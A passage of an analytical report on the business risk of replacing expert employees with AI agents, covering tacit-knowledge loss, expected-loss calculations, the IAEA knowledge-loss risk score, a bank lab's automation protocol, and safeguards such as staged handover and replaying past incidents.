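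It is also hard to argue for spending on prevention when nothing is visibly wrong. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) includes interviews with hospital staff who use AI to plan radiation treatment. Some clinicians worried that their skills were fading, while one administrator asked, "If everything looks good, what exactly is the problem?"

Even the visible savings may not improve a firm's results. In a Gartner survey of 350 executives at companies with at least $1 billion in revenue, about 80% reported workforce reductions, but the cuts did not correlate with a higher return on investment (Angelo 2026, in Fortune).

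Finally, the firm doesn't bear all of L. If p is 0.25 and suppliers and customers bear 40% of the €700,000, the firm's own expected loss falls to €52,500 a year. Replacing Marta then appears to gain the firm €27,500, although everyone together loses €7,500. The gap between the firm's result and the combined result is probably widest in critical infrastructure.

Insurance could correct some of this. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that managers often resist safety spending that reduces profits, and that insurers can make firms face future costs now by raising premiums. But insurers' staff may also want to sell policies now and leave their successors to deal with the consequences. An insurer would have to estimate p, which the firm itself can't do well, and the premium on a liability policy would reflect only harm the firm would have to pay for.

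### Paying for knowledge the firm no longer needs

Firms can also make the opposite mistake and keep expensive staff for knowledge that is obsolete or easy to recover. Knowing why the bank's program pauses for two seconds may be worth nothing by now. If the company in the example needs Marta's knowledge only once in 20 years, keeping her in case of trouble costs it €62,500 a year.

The gap between newer and older OpenAI models in the test with hidden facts suggests that the share a firm can recover is also rising. If better agents raised c from 0.5 to 0.9, replacing Marta would gain €66,000 a year instead of €10,000. A firm that decided against replacement a year ago should therefore check again. Catrinescu distinguishes the tacit skills common to a whole occupation, which AI vendors will gradually learn, from knowledge of one firm's clients, old systems and past decisions, which they have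 no way to learn.

Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, model how much a firm should involve staff in work that AI usually does better. A firm with more reliable AI needs a person to step in less often. But people learn best from a system that mostly works and occasionally fails, so it can be best to involve staff most when the AI is moderately reliable. A firm whose agents almost never fail may be right to let staff lose most of their manual skill.

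Staff have reasons to overstate how much depends on them. If a company keeps whoever holds unwritten knowledge, it rewards people for not writing things down. The company can reduce both problems by testing what depends on a person instead of asking them.

### Scoring jobs by the risk of losing knowledge

Nuclear operators can't afford to estimate every L in money, so many of them rank people by a simple score. The IAEA's *Knowledge Loss Risk Management in Nuclear Organizations*, a 2017 guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency, multiplies two ratings from 1 to 5:

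total risk = attrition factor × position factor

The attrition factor is 5 if the person will probably leave this year or next, and 1 if departure is about six or more years away. The position factor is 5 if the person's knowledge is critical, unique and undocumented, the knowledge takes three to five years to acquire, and no one is ready to replace the person. It is 1 if the firm can easily hire someone with the same knowledge. A score of 20 or more when the two factors are multiplied calls for immediate action, including a plan to retain the knowledge and a successor who shadows the person. The South African utility Eskom lists the same factors in its *Nuclear Engineering Knowledge Management Standard* (2024).

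Retirements are spread out over time, but a firm that replaces staff with agents chooses when they leave. Everyone it plans to replace then has an attrition factor of 5, so all those with a position factor of 4 or 5 reach the top band at the same time. The firm may then have more urgent handovers than its experts have time for.

Multiplying the ratings can hide urgency. Someone with unique knowledge who will leave in the fourth year from now scores only 3 × 5 = 15, although training a successor could take longer than the time left. The IAEA therefore recommends a retention plan for anyone with a position factor of 5. It also warns that managers tend to rate high performers as irreplaceable, and asks the management team to review the ratings together. The guide is expert opinion based on practice at nuclear plants. It suggests counting a plant as successful if it has carried out more than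 80% of its plans, among other measures, but this doesn't establish that the successors can do the work.

Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), in *When Not to Automate*, propose a protocol for the decision to automate itself. They work at the AI lab of the Spanish bank Santander, though the protocol is not the bank's official policy. A job must first offer a net benefit of at least 15%. It then gets scores from 0 to 1 for lost tacit knowledge, lost resilience, regulatory exposure and lost trust. The first of these is

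TKE = 0.4(1 − κ) + 0.3·IR + 0.3·CM

Here κ (kappa) is how fully someone could write down the judgment the job requires, IR is how hard it would be to rebuild the knowledge, and CM is how much harm errors would cause. The firm keeps the person if the score is 0.70 or higher. In the lab's invented examples, invoice entry scores 0.00 and senior architecture review scores 0.80. A job that passes each separate test still needs human supervision if the weighted average of its four risk scores reaches 0.60.

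The lab's staff chose the weights by consensus in early 2026, without data on what happened after real automation decisions. They are checking the protocol against past decisions but have no results yet. They also haven't tested whether two analysts would rate the same job alike.

Marta's job shows a weakness in the formula. Suppose the job is well documented, needs moderate judgment, three years' experience and six months' training, and has an exception on 1% of nights. Only she holds the knowledge, errors have a high impact, and two other tasks depend on hers. The protocol's scales give κ = 0.74, IR = 0.36 and CM = 0.54, so TKE is 0.37, and rating the impact as critical raises it only to 0.43. The formula scores a job with rare exceptions as easier to write down, but a rare exception that nobody has written down is the knowledge the company would lose. The resilience test might still protect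 the job if the company has no manual fallback.

Two other features of the protocol deserve wider use. It assumes that the knowledge risk rises by 0.03 a year, so a job that scores 0.62 today would cross the threshold within three years, and the firm would set a date to reconsider. The lab's software does not yet include this feature. The protocol also warns of "automation debt" when agents do at least 80% of a process, measured by time, even if each step was safe to automate alone. It drops the warning if regulation requires a person at any step, which seems too lenient, since someone who reviews one step of a loan application may be unable to carry out the other four.

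### Safeguards and the evidence for them

The decision rule also limits what a firm should pay for a safeguard. In the example, raising c from 0.5 to 0.6 is worth 0.2 × 0.1 × €700,000, or €14,000 a year. Nobody seems to have tested the following six safeguards in a firm that had replaced its staff with agents, so the evidence comes from other settings or from theory.

**Overlap between staff and agents.** Contact with experienced people passed on enough knowledge to the car plant's second shift but not to Naur's group B, and neither case involved agents. With an agent, someone also has to record Marta's corrections. The overlap should include the rarest scheduled event, such as a year end. Even a year's overlap will probably miss a fault that occurs every four years. Capturing experts' judgment successfully may also weaken the reason to keep them. In Catrinescu's model, the number of senior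 staff halves by 2037 at a firm that captures their judgment, and not until 2051 at one that doesn't.

**A firm can name an owner for each system.** A simulation by Rigby and colleagues suggests that, in software, having successors reduces the risk of loss only modestly. Singh and colleagues point to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, where a person must review AI-written code and answer for it. This rule doesn't ensure that the person understands the system. Nobody has measured how many systems one person can own while agents do the work.

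**Practice in manual operation.** There is fairly good evidence that unused skills fade, and nuclear operators must requalify regularly. There is much less evidence that occasional practice prevents this in office work. One clinician in the radiation study made at least one treatment plan a week without AI to keep in practice, but nobody measured the effect. Singh and colleagues list other methods, including requiring staff to handle a minimum number of cases without AI before they may use it, and having them commit to a judgment before they see the AI's answer. Shell requires early-career employees to frame a problem themselves first. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites research, drawing on aviation, warning that people may not notice their own skills fading. A firm should therefore time and score the practice sessions instead of asking staff whether they feel ready.

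**Call-back agreements.** A firm can pay a departing expert to answer questions for a year or two. One retired developer Robillard interviewed did this without pay, but others had forgotten too much to help. Such an agreement also helps only when someone notices that there is a question to ask. Results from the SHL survey suggest signing it before the person leaves, though the questions were about returning to a job, not taking an occasional call. Bussewitz reports that many laid-off people don't want to go back, and that Georgetown professor Brooks Holtom advises those who do to ask for a renewable one-year contract with a payment if the firm ends it early. No study has measured how often call-back agreements work.

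**Staged handover.** Tewari's model supports starting with a trial, provided that what the firm learns still applies at full scale. A trial that covers only ordinary nights would teach Marta's company almost nothing about quarter ends. The company would do better to let the agent propose every action, including the difficult ones, and have Marta approve each until she rarely has to correct one. It should not announce job cuts before then, because she and her colleagues might leave early or stop explaining their corrections. There is no field evidence on whether staged handovers preserve more knowledge than sudden ones.

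A firm can test how well it copes without an expert before she leaves. Marta could take two weeks off over a quarter end, with nobody allowed to phone her, while the agent and her colleagues run the payments on a copy of the system. They would write down every question they wanted to ask her. The car plant coped well with absences, but its jobs were easier to cover than Marta's. Jäger and colleagues measured the same thing by studying workers' sudden deaths, after which nobody could ask the worker anything.

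The company can also estimate c by replaying old incidents without Marta. Suppose the agent and her colleagues solve seven of ten. If the incidents were equally costly, the best estimate of c is 0.7, but with so few cases the true share could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. The company breaks even at 43%, so it would need to replay more incidents before relying on the result. It can replay only incidents that somebody remembers or recorded, and Marta is the best person to list any that are missing before she leaves.
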